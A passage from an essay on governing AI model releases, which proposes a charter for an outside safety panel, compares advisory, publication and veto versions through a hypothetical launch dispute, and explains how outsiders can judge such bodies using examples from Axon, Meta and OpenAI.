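7. **Funding.** The Developer will pay three years' costs into an irrevocable trust before the first review.
8. **Publication.** The Developer has four days to redact information in the listed categories. Six days after its vote, the Panel may publish its findings, any dissent and the directors' answer. Members who resign may publish their reasons under the same rules.
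9. **Amendment.** A change needs the consent of five members and takes effect 60 days after publication. It does not apply to a model already under review.
10. **Enforcement.** The Panel may ask a court to enforce this charter. The Developer will repeat clauses 1 to 5 in its public safety framework.

The first clause covers announcements because a chief executive who has publicly promised a product will be embarrassed to withdraw it. It also covers outside trials, such as Axon's in Edmonton.

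The deadline in clause 3 prevents the Panel from blocking a model by never voting. The 20 days begin only when the Panel has full access, so the developer cannot shorten the review by handing over only some of the test results.

Thirty days is enough time to check a finished model, but by then its basic design is hard to change. Axon's first board found it essential to see ideas before the company began designing a product, when changes were still easy to make. The developer should therefore also brief the Panel informally when it starts training a large model, though the Panel would not have to approve anything at that stage.

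### Checking the charter against five questions

Schuett and colleagues organise the design of an ethics board around five questions. Applied to this charter, they reveal several gaps.

| Question | Clauses that answer it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the body responsible for? | 1, 2 and 4 | Models that the developer uses only internally, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| What is its legal structure? | 10, in part | The name of the entity that signs the charter and can sue |
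| Who are its members? | 6 | Required expertise, working hours and rules on conflicts of interest |
| How does it decide, and are its decisions binding? | 3 and 4 | Quorum, majority and the right to call a meeting |
| What resources does it have? | 2 and 7 | Staff and money for outside experts |

The first problem could come from the missing voting rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority can bias a body towards inaction, and that a body that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency. The Panel could set a quorum of five and let any two members call an online meeting at a day's notice. It should also require at least four votes to delay a release, because otherwise three members at a meeting of five could hold up a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

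Axon's board offers a model for hearing from staff. It named one of its members as an ombudsperson whom employees could contact about ethical concerns without the board revealing their identities.

The Panel's budget has to be large enough for it to meet its deadlines. Axon paid each adviser $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each full meeting, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings. A body that has 20 days to judge a model needs far more of its members' time. If all seven members spend ten days on each of four reviews a year, they will work 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 days in total. At $2,000 a day, their fees would be $560,000 a year, excluding staff, testing and insurance.

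Schuett and colleagues also point out that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board to do it. The charter should therefore require the developer to finish its own safety tests before it submits a model.

### A vote ten days before launch

Suppose the developer plans to launch a model on 30 June and expects it to earn $40 million a week in profit. The Panel receives full access on 31 May. In the Panel's tests, with all safeguards on, the model produces a working attack on a water company's control system in 6 of 50 attempts.

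The Panel votes on 20 June. Five members want to delay the launch by 30 days, until 30 July, so that the developer can build and test a better filter. The other two would let 200 vetted customers use the model from 30 June and make everyone else wait for the filter. If competitors take all the sales the developer misses, the full delay costs the developer about $171 million (30 ÷ 7 weeks × $40 million a week).

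The result depends on which of the three versions of the charter applies. The contractual veto uses all ten clauses. The middle version lets the Panel only recommend a delay, and the directors can reject that recommendation by a simple majority. The purely advisory version also drops clauses 5, 8 and 10, and the Panel's members have signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

| Date | Purely advisory | Publication and duty to respond | Contractual veto |
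|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | The Panel tells the chief executive | The Panel writes to every director | The Panel writes to every director, and the developer may not launch before 30 July |
| 21 June | The chief executive asks staff for their views | The Panel sends the developer its draft report | The Panel sends the developer its draft report |
| 22–24 June | The chief executive keeps the launch date | Directors question staff, and the developer marks redactions | Directors question staff, and the developer marks redactions |
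| 25 June | The Panel asks for a meeting, which the chief executive can decline | Directors reject the full delay but adopt the limited launch | Directors vote 4–3 to override the Panel, one vote too few |
| 26 June | Members discuss resigning | The Panel publishes its report and the directors' answer | The Panel publishes its report and the directors' answer |
| 27–29 June | Members can resign but cannot reveal the test results | Customers, staff and officials can object, and directors can vote again | If the developer still prepares to launch, the Panel asks a judge for a temporary order |
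| 30 June | Full launch | Launch to 200 vetted customers | No launch |
| Who can refuse the delay | The chief executive | A majority of the directors | Five of the seven directors, or a judge who declines to enforce it |

Under a **purely advisory** charter, the Panel can still get its way if it persuades the chief executive, who could easily reply that the Panel's own members disagreed about the delay. If all five members of the majority resigned on 27 June, the public would learn that they had lost confidence in the developer but not that the model could attack water companies.

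**Publication and duty to respond.** Under the middle charter, the directors have to explain why 6 successful attacks in 50 are acceptable, knowing that their explanation will be published four days before the launch. The minority's plan is much easier for them to defend. If the 200 vetted customers bring in a quarter of the expected profit, the limited launch costs the developer about $129 million over the 30 days, compared with $171 million for a full delay.

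This result is far from certain. Directors who expect little public reaction could approve the full launch, and four days is a short time for an attorney general to act. The charter guarantees that the directors will consider and answer the evidence, but not that they will agree.

**Contractual veto.** Under this charter the model stays unreleased unless the directors or a judge intervene, whereas under the other two it launches unless someone stops it. The developer can also ask the Panel to reconsider. If new tests led two of the five members who voted for a delay to change their votes, the Panel would be four to three against it.

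The size of the Panel's majority matters because it affects how many directors it takes to override the Panel. If one more Panel member had opposed the delay, the Panel would still have required it by four votes to three, but four directors, instead of five, could have overridden it. The directors' 4–3 vote on 25 June would then have overridden the delay, and the model would have launched on time.

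The veto is also temporary. If the new filter still lets through 3 of 50 attacks on 30 July, the Panel can renew the delay until 29 August. After that, the directors can launch the model even if the Panel still objects. A longer veto would better protect the public against a flaw that takes months to fix. But fewer developers would agree to it, and a stockholder could more easily argue that it took too much power from the directors.

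All three versions depend on when the Panel gets access. If the developer had provided the full test results only on 10 June, the Panel would have had until 30 June to vote, and under clause 2 the launch would have had to move to 10 July. An advisory panel could complain about the late delivery but could not make the developer wait.

### How an outsider can judge a safety body

Companies and advisers often cite the share of recommendations that the company adopted. As with Meta's Oversight Board, that share gives trivial and expensive changes equal weight. Suppose one body makes 20 recommendations, and the developer adopts the 18 that make small changes to documents but rejects the two that would delay a model. Another body makes ten, and the developer adopts three, one of which delays a launch at a cost of $171 million. The second body has clearly had more influence, even though its adoption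 rate is 30% and the first body's is 90%.

A high rate is also weak evidence about the next serious dispute. By the end of 2021, Axon had accepted several of its board's recommendations, but six months later most of the board's members had resigned.

An outsider can learn more from a change of plan that followed the body's objection and went against the company's commercial interest. By this standard, Axon's 2019 decision to leave out face recognition is weaker evidence of outside pressure than it looks. Axon had told its board that no staff were then working on putting face matching into a product, so the company may have given up little. The pause of the Taser drone is better evidence, because Smith had publicly committed himself to the project days earlier.

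An outsider can also check whether the body saw a proposal before the company announced it, signed contracts for it or promised it to investors. OpenAI's well-being council discussed adult mode about three months after Altman had announced it. Axon brought its original drone proposal to the board more than a year before the board voted, which was a good sign, but then announced a different use without giving the board time to study it.

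Unanswered recommendations are another useful sign. A developer might reply to 30 minor suggestions within two weeks and leave one about release decisions open for nine months. A public list with the date of each recommendation and reply would make this obvious. Without one, an outsider can ask the body how many recommendations are overdue and what the oldest one concerns. If the body is not allowed to answer, it probably has little power to embarrass the company.

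Finally, an outsider should check who has left the body, when and why. A company rarely needs to dismiss critics openly if it can let their terms expire. If two members vote against a launch in March and the company declines to renew only those two in June, that deserves an explanation, even if the company followed its rules. Resignations are harder to interpret. They may show that the company ignores its advisers, but also that the advisers were independent enough to leave. Former members' public statements can help distinguish the two, if their contracts let them speak.
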